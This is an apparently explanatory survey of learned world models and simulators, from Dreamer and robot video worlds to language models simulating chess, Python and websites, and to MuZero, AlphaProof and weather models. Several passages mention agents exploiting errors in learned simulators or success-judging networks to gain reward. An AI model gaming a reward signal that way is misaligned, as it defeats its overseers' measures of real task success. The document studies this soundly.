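The Dreamer programs practise on predicted hidden states. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a game of exploring and building, without human examples. But it kept playing the real game as it learned, and each practice sequence lasted only 15 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that even 15 steps are enough for the model's errors to build up.

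Dreamer 4 removed the real game from training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. A transformer first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The program then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which came from labelled events in the recordings, such as crafting a tool. Finally it practised in the learned world by reinforcement learning. Several choices keep this practice close to what the model knows:

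- Every practice sequence starts from a moment in the recordings.
- A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitates human players.
- The model predicts each frame from slightly noisy versions of the earlier ones, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in its own output.
- The frame predictor trains on a uniform sample of all the play during the imitation stage, while the policy imitates only successful stretches. A predictor that saw mostly successes would learn to expect them too often.

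Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. In 1,000 one-hour tests in the real game, Dreamer 4 got one in 0.7 percent, or about seven games. No earlier program had got a diamond without playing the real game or a copy of it during training. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for an imitation program built on a large pretrained vision-language model. Compared with imitation alone, practice in the learned world helped most at the hardest stages.

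Hafner and colleagues also let a person play inside the learned world. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. But Dreamer 4's model bases each prediction on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. An agent could learn to exploit such faults, and because it never plays the real game during training, only the restrictions on its practice prevent this.

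Most of the recordings don't need to include the players' actions. The model was trained with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. On one measure of picture accuracy, it achieved 85 percent of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another it achieved 100 percent. This matters for learning from ordinary video, which doesn't record the controls people pressed. But all the recordings came from the real Minecraft program, which determined the result of every action in them.

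### Generated video worlds for robots

By 2026 researchers were using video models to train robots. Such a model takes camera images and a planned arm movement, and generates video of what would follow. A second network usually estimates whether the task succeeded, so the agent can exploit that network's errors as well as errors in the video model's physics.

In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of robot policy in seven learned video worlds, then tested it in the hand-written simulator that had produced the worlds' training recordings. Training in the learned worlds improved the policy, but less than training in the simulator did. In a small trial with a real robot lifting a bottle, policies trained in learned worlds still completed only 25 to 30 percent of the task, up from 10 percent before that training.

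Realistic output is a poor guide to how useful a model will be. Jin and colleagues extended several video models to predict what a robot's touch sensors would register. On a standard measure of similarity to the real readings, Genie Envisioner scored 0.456 and Vidar scored 0.278. Yet the controller built on Genie Envisioner never inserted an HDMI plug, while the one built on Vidar succeeded in 70 percent of trials. Inserting a plug depends on details like the moment of contact, which barely affect a score averaged over the whole picture.

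Another fault is specific to training. A video model that has mostly seen successful demonstrations may show bread landing in the toaster even when the gripper moves to the wrong place, so the agent is rewarded for a bad movement. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tests for this and introduces WorldSync, a model trained to follow actions more closely. In four tasks on real robots, policies trained in WorldSync had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than policies given the same amount of training in an earlier model. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so 12 points is a difference of three trials, but the result is more convincing because WorldSync did better in all four tasks.

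The larger gains on real robots come from systems that use a generated world alongside real experience. *WorldSample* (2026) adds generated steps to the data that a robot collects as it learns. It averaged 82 percent success over five tasks, compared with 56 percent for a method that learned from real steps alone. Its video model predicted poorly until the researchers adapted it to recordings of that particular robot. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations and trains it further with feedback from a world model, so that the robot's actions better match the outcomes it predicts. Success on four real tasks rose from 43.4 to 75.1 percent.

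Hand-written simulators are still used for the same purpose. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026) describes a general reasoning model that learned by trial and error to control a robot arm in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving household objects. Its success rate in the simulator rose from 1.6 to 74.4 percent, and the skills carried over to a real robot. Because the 74.4 percent was measured in simulation, it can't be compared with the real-robot results from the generated worlds.

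## Using a language model as its own simulator

A language model is a network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Text can describe a chess position, the variables of a running program or the contents of a web page, so a language model can learn to predict what a move, a line of code or a click will change. The same model can then both simulate the results of actions and choose which actions to take. Board games are the easiest place to test this because ordinary code can check every prediction.

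### One model for rules, moves and values

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, entirely on text about games. Given a position and a move, MAV writes the next position, lists the legal moves with a chance of winning for each, and names the best one. If the game is over, it writes the result. MAV writes out the whole board, so people and programs can check the position, whereas MuZero's hidden states only had to lead to the right values.

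The training data contained 3.1 billion chess positions with 54.3 billion move values, 1.2 billion positions from Chess960, and smaller sets from Connect Four and Hex. The chess positions came from Lichess and from computer championships, and Stockfish analysed most of them for one second each.

On chess puzzles, 99.9 percent of the moves MAV chose were legal, and 100.0 percent of its updated boards were correct, after rounding. On random boards unlike any in normal play, both figures were 99.6 percent. If errors at that rate are independent, MAV would get every board right in about 96 percent of ten-move lines.

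Schultz and colleagues added search in two ways. In external search, an ordinary MCTS program runs outside the model and calls it once for each new node. The model supplies the board, the legal moves and the values, so the search never uses the game's rules. If the program can't parse the model's output, it assigns the node a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids that node. This check catches malformed text but misses a well-formed board with a piece on the wrong square.

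| Chess program | Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---:|---:|
| MAV without search | 2923 | – |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| MAV, 1,000 simulations | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| MAV, 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 seconds |
| Stockfish 16, highest level | 3474 | 2 seconds |

The searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2926 in the same tournament, about the same as MAV without search. The scale is based on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and MAV, at twelve minutes per move, was too slow to play those. The 286 points MAV gained from search are therefore more informative than its rating of 3209 with search. In Hex, a game engine still supplied the rules because MAV had not been trained enough to track the board.

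In internal search, the model writes out the search itself. Schultz and colleagues built small search trees from positions that Stockfish had evaluated, turned them into text, and trained MAV further on a mix of 40 percent search trees and 60 percent original training data. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. In one example, the model first rates a queen move to d6 highest, then writes out the replies to its top three moves and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions. In games, it played better when it wrote larger trees. The researchers stopped each game once one side was twelve pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions.

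With internal search, the language model also carries out the search loop, which people had written for every program from AlphaGo to MuZero. But MAV still depends indirectly on the exact rules, because it learned from the judgements of a game engine that uses them.

### Boards inferred from lists of moves

MAV and the chess transformer of Mészáros and colleagues both receive a written board. A model that sees only the list of moves has to work out where the pieces are. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained such a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, written as lists of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. Only 0.01 percent of its predicted moves were illegal. When they trained it without the games that began with one of the four possible first moves, the rate rose only to 0.02 percent, so the model could not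 have been relying on memorized games.

They also trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the internal numbers to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to suit the new board, which shows that the model was using this information to choose moves. In Adam Karvonen's (2024) study of a model trained on the move lists of real chess games, probes identified more than 99 percent of squares correctly.

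A model can track a game inconsistently even when the board can be read from its internal activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), proposed two further tests. If two move sequences lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should recognize continuations that are legal after only one of them. An Othello model trained on random games did well on both tests. One trained on championship games did badly, although nearly all its predicted moves were legal.

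Models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan had the same problem. They almost always proposed legal turns, but a street map reconstructed from their predictions contained impossible streets. When researchers forced a random detour at about one turn in a hundred, a model trained on shortest routes reached its destination only about two-thirds of the time, down from nearly always. MuZero's learned model was similarly weakest on actions that its policy rarely chose. Random games and random routes include moves that a good player or driver would avoid, so a model trained on them learns what follows from mistakes.

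### General language models at chess

Models trained on all kinds of text play chess much worse than MAV. Dionisopoulos and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has an estimated rating of about 1700, but it predicts the next move directly, without reasoning in words first. OpenAI's o3 won a 2025 exhibition for reasoning models organized by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, but the models there often made illegal moves or simple blunders. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

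Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to reason about chess, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It beat gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 17 times as many parameters, on several chess tests. Training it first to name the best move gave the best final results, but its written reasoning then often didn't match the move it chose. Training it first to predict four to six half-moves of best play, followed by the change in Stockfish's score, gave similar results, and its reasoning matched its moves. One likely reason is that predicting a sequence of moves requires the model to learn what each move does.

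Researchers trained a model on searches written out in ordinary language, which made it worse. They suspect that the examples contained too much repetitive wording and too few moves and values. MAV, by contrast, improved by learning to write searches. Its search trees were compact, and it was already a strong chess player before it learned to write them.

### Predicting what a program will do

The rules of a programming language are as exact as those of chess, and an interpreter, the software that runs a program, can check any prediction of what the program will do. Researchers have trained models to predict a program's intermediate steps since at least 2021. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that even then this worked better than predicting only the final output.

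*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) trained Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to predict how Python code runs. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before each line. From these records, the model learned to predict which line runs next and what the variables are afterward. For example, if x is 3 and the line is y = x + 1, the model should add y = 4 to the variables and then predict the next line.

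On CruxEval, a test of short Python functions, the model predicted 96.9 percent of the intermediate states exactly and 88.0 percent of the final outputs when it wrote a trace (a line-by-line record of the program running). When it reasoned in ordinary language instead, it predicted 94.3 percent of the outputs but used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a trace. With reasoning, the model was also about 94 percent accurate at judging whether small programs would ever stop, which an interpreter can't determine for a program that runs forever. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, judged this equally well.

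Better prediction did not necessarily make a model better at programming. Meta's team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data and tested them on CruxEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Training data added | Correct outputs on CruxEval | Software problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
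| Code changes and program traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agents' work sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The traces made the model much better at predicting outputs but did not help it repair software, whereas records of agents editing files and running commands did. A line-by-line simulator seems of limited use to a programmer who mostly needs to find the right file and understand an error message.

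In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for the causes of the larger model's mistakes. Text strings made up 46 percent of the outputs on CruxEval but 73 percent of the wrong answers. The model applied five nested functions without error to numbers, lists and other kinds of data, though with only ten examples of each kind. On strings, accuracy fell from 75 percent with two nested functions to 25 percent with five. The likely cause is the way the model divides text into tokens. The two characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but that token doesn't appear in the string "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find them there.

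Long programs showed a different weakness. When Rahmani gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The model usually calculated the new values correctly but miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When outside code supplied the correct line at each step, the model got 90 percent of 128-step programs right. Ordinary code can easily keep track of the current line, so this part of the simulator's work is a poor candidate for the model to take over.

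### Websites, tools and text worlds

Companies want language-model agents to practise on websites and office software, but real sites are slow, and an agent's mistakes there can have lasting effects. A second language model can simulate the site by writing the page or message that would follow each action. *WebWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that was trained on more than a million recorded sessions and can continue for 30 or more turns. The model in *DynaWeb* (2026) learns only to describe what an action changes, then applies that description to the old page.

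In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how faithful such simulators are over whole tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of recorded sessions in each of several text environments. Agents then tried tasks inside the model, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. If the simulator is faithful, the replayed actions should succeed about as often as agents do when they work in the real environment from the start.

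| Environment | Exact next-step predictions | Success in the real environment | Success when replayed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

One-step accuracy poorly predicted how well whole sessions would transfer. TextWorld's score was low partly because exact matching counts different wordings of the same situation as errors. In WebShop the model also had to invent search results, and success fell by a third. The household and science simulators had an advantage because they received a full description of the starting situation, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of closed drawers.

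A general model that is only prompted to act as the environment is a less accurate simulator than one trained to do it. In ALFWorld, the best model that Li and colleagues prompted, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted 77.0 percent of next steps exactly after seeing three examples, while the trained model predicted 99.9 percent. The gap was smaller in WebShop, where the best prompted model reached 66.1 percent and the trained one 79.1 percent.

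A common fault is that the simulator's responses don't reflect earlier changes. If an agent deletes a file, the command may print nothing, but reading the file twenty turns later should give an error. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a separate record of the current state. The system extracts rules and examples from old sessions, and a language model uses them to propose each response and each change to the record. Ordinary code checks the proposed changes against the extracted rules before accepting them. Across nine environments, this gave more faithful responses than prompting alone, and agents' actions remained valid more often in the real environment.

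*Web World Models* (2025) relies even more on code. Ordinary web software defines the state and rules of the simulated worlds, and a language model supplies only descriptions and stories.

Practice in these simulators can improve agents in the real environment. Li and colleagues improved agents by using their simulators to check risky actions beforehand, generate extra training sessions, and prepare agents for reinforcement learning. The size of the gains depended on how complex the environment was and how much of its possible behaviour the recordings covered. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced a system called DreamGym and reported that agents trained only on generated interactions matched agents trained by reinforcement learning in the real environments. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), simulators trained by reinforcement learning are more faithful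 than those that only imitate recorded responses.

### Writing the rules as code

A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. This reverses the direction of the AlphaGo series, because the rules are again in a program that people can read and run. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that using such a program is also faster, since a search that calls a language model at every step is very slow. Researchers call the program a code world model, although it has little in common with Meta's model of that name.

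Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to write the programs:

1. Play five games with random moves and record every position, legal move and reward.
2. Give the language model the records and the written rules, and have it write Python functions for the legal moves, the next position, the end of the game and the result.
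3. Turn every recorded step into a test, and run the tests.
4. Send any errors back to the language model for correction, until every test passes or the model has made 500 attempts.
5. Choose moves with MCTS, using the finished code and 1,000 simulations per move.

Writing the program for Connect Four took two calls to the language model on average, and backgammon took about 17. Search using the finished programs played against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and against the same kind of search using the true rules. Each pairing played 200 games. Two of the five games without hidden information were new, so Gemini could not have learned them in training.

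| Game | Wins against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins–losses against search with the true rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalized chess | 200 | 189 | 67–60 |

A player who fails to give a legal move in time forfeits, and the players did not receive a list of legal moves. The results in backgammon and generalized chess therefore mainly show that Gemini couldn't follow the rules reliably. Connect Four is better evidence for the value of search, because Gemini lost every game even though it played legally in almost all of them.

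Lehrach and colleagues describe the search with generated code as about equal to the search with the true rules in all five games, but their detailed results show that it lost 185 of 200 games of backgammon. The generated code was right on 99.93 percent of the backgammon test steps, and the results don't show whether the remaining errors caused the losses.

Games with hidden cards were harder. In gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure, the code still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls. The program using this code beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited nearly every game. The program itself forfeited 94 percent of its games against the search with the true rules. Overall, the method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games.

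Code that passes every test can still lack an important rule. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decided only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent programs. Code without the rule could pass all its tests and agree with the true game on at least 98 percent of the positions visited during search. A program using that code won 40.4 percent of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5 percent in a fair match.

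The expected harm is

danger = c·(1 − r)^N

where c is the loss in win rate from missing the rule, r is the chance that a random game triggers it, and N is the number of test games. Here c is 0.091 and r is 0.025. Five random games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss the rule with probability 0.975⁵, or 88 percent, so the expected loss is 0.080. With 100 games, the chance of missing it is about 8 percent and the expected loss about 0.007. The formula assumes that the language model will correct the code once a test exposes the error.

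That assumption often failed. Aguilar Martín gave models from the GPT-5 family many more examples of the omitted rule at work, including some from positions that a search would reach, but the models still did not infer the rule. They translated written rules into code well, so completing the written rules worked better than adding examples.

Tests on competent play find such errors more easily than tests on random play. In another game, built to have a fault that random play almost never reaches, the faulty code passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game by a trusted planner, the code failed four checks. But this method needs a strong player that already has the correct rules, and one may not exist for a new game.

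### Tree search over reasoning

AlphaZero's search can also run over steps of reasoning instead of moves. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried this while developing its reasoning model R1 and described the attempt as unsuccessful in its January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into steps, searched over those steps using a value network, and trained both the model and the value network on the results, much as AlphaGo Zero had done.

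DeepSeek gave two main reasons for the failure. First, text has far more branches than a board game. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, whereas a language model such as Meta's Code World Model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each node, but the model then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, the value network guided every step of the search, so its errors directly affected the solutions, and DeepSeek struggled to train one that judged unfinished reasoning accurately. Without good value estimates, the search couldn't keep producing better training examples. DeepSeek found that search with an existing value network could improve answers when the model was in use, but it could not make repeated rounds of search and training work.

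R1 instead learned by writing complete solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was correct. This resembles AlphaGo's early self-play training, which rewarded every move in a won game. In mathematics, checking the answer replaces determining who won, and the method doesn't need to evaluate partial solutions.

The cycle of search and training can work when the search has more outside help. *rStar-Math*, which Microsoft researchers published in the same month as DeepSeek's report, had a model write each step of a solution in words and as Python code, and the search kept only the steps whose code ran. The researchers estimated a step's value from how often solutions continuing from it reached the correct answer. They then trained the value network only to rank better steps above worse ones, which is easier than predicting an exact score. After four rounds of search and training,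 a model with 7 billion parameters solved 90.0 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 58.8 percent.

*DeepSearch*, published in September 2025, used tree search during reinforcement learning for mathematics. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged about 63 percent on a group of mathematics tests, the best result for its size at the time. It used less than a fifth of the computing time of a longer run of ordinary training. Both systems trained on problems with known answers. Programs that search for formal proofs go further by having a proof checker test every step.

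## Deciding whether a simulator outside games can be replaced

Engineers surround a language model with ordinary software that runs its tools, tests its answers and decides when it should stop. Some expect later models to take over most of this work, much as networks replaced rollouts and then, in MuZero's search, the game rules. The comparison with games holds better for some of these jobs than for others. Outside games, researchers have replaced the simulator in some systems and deliberately kept it in others.

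### The argument from precedent

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything that lets it act. The harness is the loop that calls the model, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. The scaffold consists of the model's instructions, tool descriptions and output format. Other writers use the two words more loosely.

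*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) lists the harness code that programmers write, including planning loops, retry rules and judges that decide when a task is finished. It predicts that almost all of it will "dissolve into the next generation of models". Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, similarly describes models that keep absorbing the harness while engineers delete the code they no longer need.

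DeepMind's researchers have been more cautious about extrapolating from games. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that MuZero's methods might help in robotics, industrial systems and other settings where the rules are unknown. David Silver, one of the lead researchers, made the same point in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, saying of the real world that "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works".

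Put together, these claims suggest an argument from precedent:

1. The external parts of today's AI systems, such as simulators, planners and checkers, do the same kinds of job as the external parts of game programs.
2. In games, those jobs passed into network weights without loss of playing strength.
3. The conditions that made this possible in games also hold elsewhere.
4. The external parts of today's systems are therefore a passing stage.

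This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The two predictions about harnesses concern language-model agents, while DeepMind's statements concern MuZero. The argument matters for safety as well as engineering, because if models can learn to do the work of a planner or simulator in their weights, the lack of a separate one in today's language models is only weak evidence that later models will be unable to plan.

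Zhang (2026), by contrast, predicts in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* that the language models people use in the near future will be what engineers now call scaffolds. On that view, the external components would become a permanent part of the product.

### Video compression

MuZero's first commercial use was in video compression. An encoder makes a video smaller by discarding detail, and must decide how much to discard from each frame. In VP9, a format that YouTube uses widely, a whole number from 0 to 255 controls this, and lower numbers keep more detail but take more bits. The whole video has a target size, so an encoder that uses too many bits on a quiet opening has too few left for a fast scene at the end. The choices also affect each other, because the encoder builds later frames from earlier ones. The open-source encoder libvpx makes these choices with hand-written rules.

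Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained a version of MuZero to choose the settings instead. The encoder first scans the whole video to collect statistics, such as the amount of motion in each frame. Before each choice, the network receives these statistics, the target, and the size and quality of the frames encoded so far. During training, the program ran 200 simulations per frame in its learned model and then passed its choice to the real encoder.

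Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a fixed standard of success would be too easy for some and impossible for others. Mandhane and colleagues therefore compared each attempt with the program's running average for the same video and target bitrate. If the target is 512 kilobits per second and earlier attempts averaged 520, a new attempt at 515 scores +1 regardless of picture quality, because it exceeds the target by less. When both the average and the new attempt are within the target, the new attempt scores +1 if its picture quality is better than average and −1 if it is worse.

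A single +1 or −1 for a whole video gives the network little information about how encoding works, so it was also trained to predict several measurements of the encoding. Mandhane and colleagues found these extra predictions crucial for learning a model that the search could use.

The researchers tested the program on 3,062 five-second video clips. Settings have to be chosen quickly, so they switched off the search and used the setting the policy network rated highest. A second version, Augmented MuZero-RC, was also rewarded for making the file smaller when it couldn't improve the picture.

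| Program choosing the settings | Bits saved at equal quality | Videos over target | Over target by more than 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| libvpx | – | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| MuZero-RC | 4.72% | 20.3% | 2.0% |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 6.28% | 16.1% | 2.3% |

The savings depend on the measure of quality. The table uses the one that the program trained on, which compares the pixels of the original and compressed frames. On VMAF, a measure designed to match viewers' judgements, the savings were only 0.53 and 1.88 percent. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4 percent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that the system was in use on most of YouTube's videos.

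Networks took over two of the simulator's three jobs. The value network evaluated unfinished encodings, and the learned model replaced the encoder during lookahead. Searching with the real encoder could have required up to 200 extra frame encodings for every frame, which is probably why a learned model was attractive. In the tests, the policy network ran without lookahead. libvpx still did the third job, encoding every training video and measuring the results.

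The finished system also still uses the encoder to compress the frames. The network receives the actual size and quality of each compressed frame before it makes the next choice, so its errors don't build up over a long chain of predictions.

### Algorithms and proofs

DeepMind built AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof after MuZero, but all three search with exact rules, as AlphaZero does. DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* attributes the new sorting and matrix multiplication algorithms to versions of AlphaZero, and the video compression to MuZero.

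AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The school method needs eight for two 2×2 matrices, but Volker Strassen found a method with seven in 1969. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game. A three-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor, records which products belong in the answer. Each move stands for one multiplication and changes the tensor S as follows:

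S_t = S_(t−1) − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and u ⊗ v ⊗ w is the grid of all the products of one entry from each list. If the tensor reaches zero after R moves, those moves give a correct algorithm with R multiplications. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, AlphaTensor found an algorithm with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is used twice.

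The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, so an exact step takes only a few thousand simple operations. Running a large network to predict the new tensor would take far more. A learned model might also predict an all-zero tensor when one nonzero entry remains, and the resulting algorithm would give wrong answers.

AlphaDev writes short sorting programs, one processor instruction at a time. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single wrong instruction can invalidate the whole program. AlphaDev therefore runs each unfinished program on test inputs and gives the network the real contents of the processor's memory. For a program that sorts three numbers, a few test inputs cover every possible order.

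Measuring speed takes much more computation. To reduce the noise in the timings, Mankowitz and colleagues measured a program 1,000 times on 10,000 random inputs each time, for a total of 10 million runs. They trained a second value output to predict the measured speed, and the search used these predictions instead of measurements. AlphaDev had to measure fewer than 240 of the 12 million programs it generated.

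AlphaDev splits a simulator's work between a learned network and a processor. The network estimates a program's speed, where a small error does little harm, while the processor checks correctness and supplies the final timings. AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions instead of 18, and its program for five has 42 instead of 46. A widely used C++ library adopted sorting routines based on its discoveries.

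AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network takes the current facts and goals in a proof and proposes next steps. Lean carries out each step and returns the new facts and goals, or an error if the step is invalid. The search builds a tree from the results. A small trusted part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each complete proof.

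The network trained on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. Lean checked whether each attempt had succeeded. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

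AlphaProof's network did learn to do some of the work of search. By the end of training, it solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not match even with far longer searches. But Lean still computed the result of every step in the search and verified proofs during training.

A learned checker would be dangerous here because a search tries so many proofs. If the checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 100,000, a search that tries a million invalid proofs of a false statement will find about ten that pass. Improving the network that proposes the steps doesn't solve this problem.

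Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. For the Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. Mistranslations did little harm in training, since they still gave AlphaProof valid problems to prove or disprove.

Stronger provers still use Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. A network can write a correct proof without Lean, but readers then need another reason to trust the proof.

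### Weather forecasting

Nobody has an exact simulator of the atmosphere. Weather services have traditionally used numerical models, which divide the air into cells and apply the equations of physics step by step. Each forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of current conditions everywhere, which the service makes by combining new observations with an earlier short forecast from the numerical model. A reanalysis applies the same process to past decades. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces the best-known reanalysis, ERA5, which covers every hour since 1940.

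DeepMind trained GraphCast (2022) on one such reanalysis, ERA5. The model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the best physics-based system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. DeepMind later trained GenCast on ERA5 too, but GenCast generates many possible forecasts instead of one.

ECMWF now runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics model, IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a lead of 12 to 24 hours over IFS in the medium range. A 24-hour lead means that AIFS's six-day forecast is about as accurate as IFS's five-day forecast.

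That comparison uses the physics model's analysis as the truth. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared both models with measurements at weather stations. Before any statistical correction, the physics model was significantly better at more stations than AIFS was, in all three regions and at every forecast length. After correction, AIFS was ahead in the tropics. The physics model's finer grid may partly explain its advantage, since a station measures conditions at a single place, but the result shows that the ranking depends on which data the forecasts are compared with.

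By September 2026, Google was running WeatherNext 3, which makes a new global forecast every hour. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model combines satellite images, which arrive within about an hour, with the latest analysis, which is always 6 to 12 hours old. The model also learns from weather stations. Because there are few stations in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas, its predictions there had strong biases. Rasp and colleagues reduced these by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

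The network has therefore taken over the forecast, which corresponds to playing a position forward in a game. The atmosphere supplies the real outcomes, but most networks learn from complete maps that a physics model produces from scattered observations, and their forecasts start from such maps too. Rasp and colleagues point out that networks trained only on these maps inherit the maps' biases.

Several groups are trying to remove this remaining dependence. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ObsCast, which makes regional forecasts up to 18 hours ahead without any data from numerical models. One network learns to fill in complete maps from station, satellite and radar observations, and a second learns to predict the next maps. Over the United States, ObsCast was more accurate than the physics-based systems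 for most near-surface conditions. At stations, its temperature forecasts were slightly less accurate than those of one physics-based system after 14 hours. Its errors grew along the Canadian border because it had too little information about weather arriving from outside the region.

Zhao and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that global forecasts from models trained only on observations were still significantly less accurate than those from physics-based systems. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype trained only on observations that now runs every day, starting from the latest 30 hours of observations. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), adding physics-based wind, temperature and humidity fields from ERA5 improved a satellite-only forecast at every forecast length.

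The two kinds of model also work well together. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) steered the physics model towards the AIFS forecast. The combination gained up to about a day and a half of accuracy in the tropics over the physics model alone and kept sharper detail than AIFS. ECMWF has meanwhile begun producing a new physics-based reanalysis, with the first part due towards the end of 2027, according to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

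### Six questions about a replacement

These cases suggest six questions to ask separately about each of a simulator's jobs, because AlphaDev's network could estimate speed but could not be trusted to check correctness.

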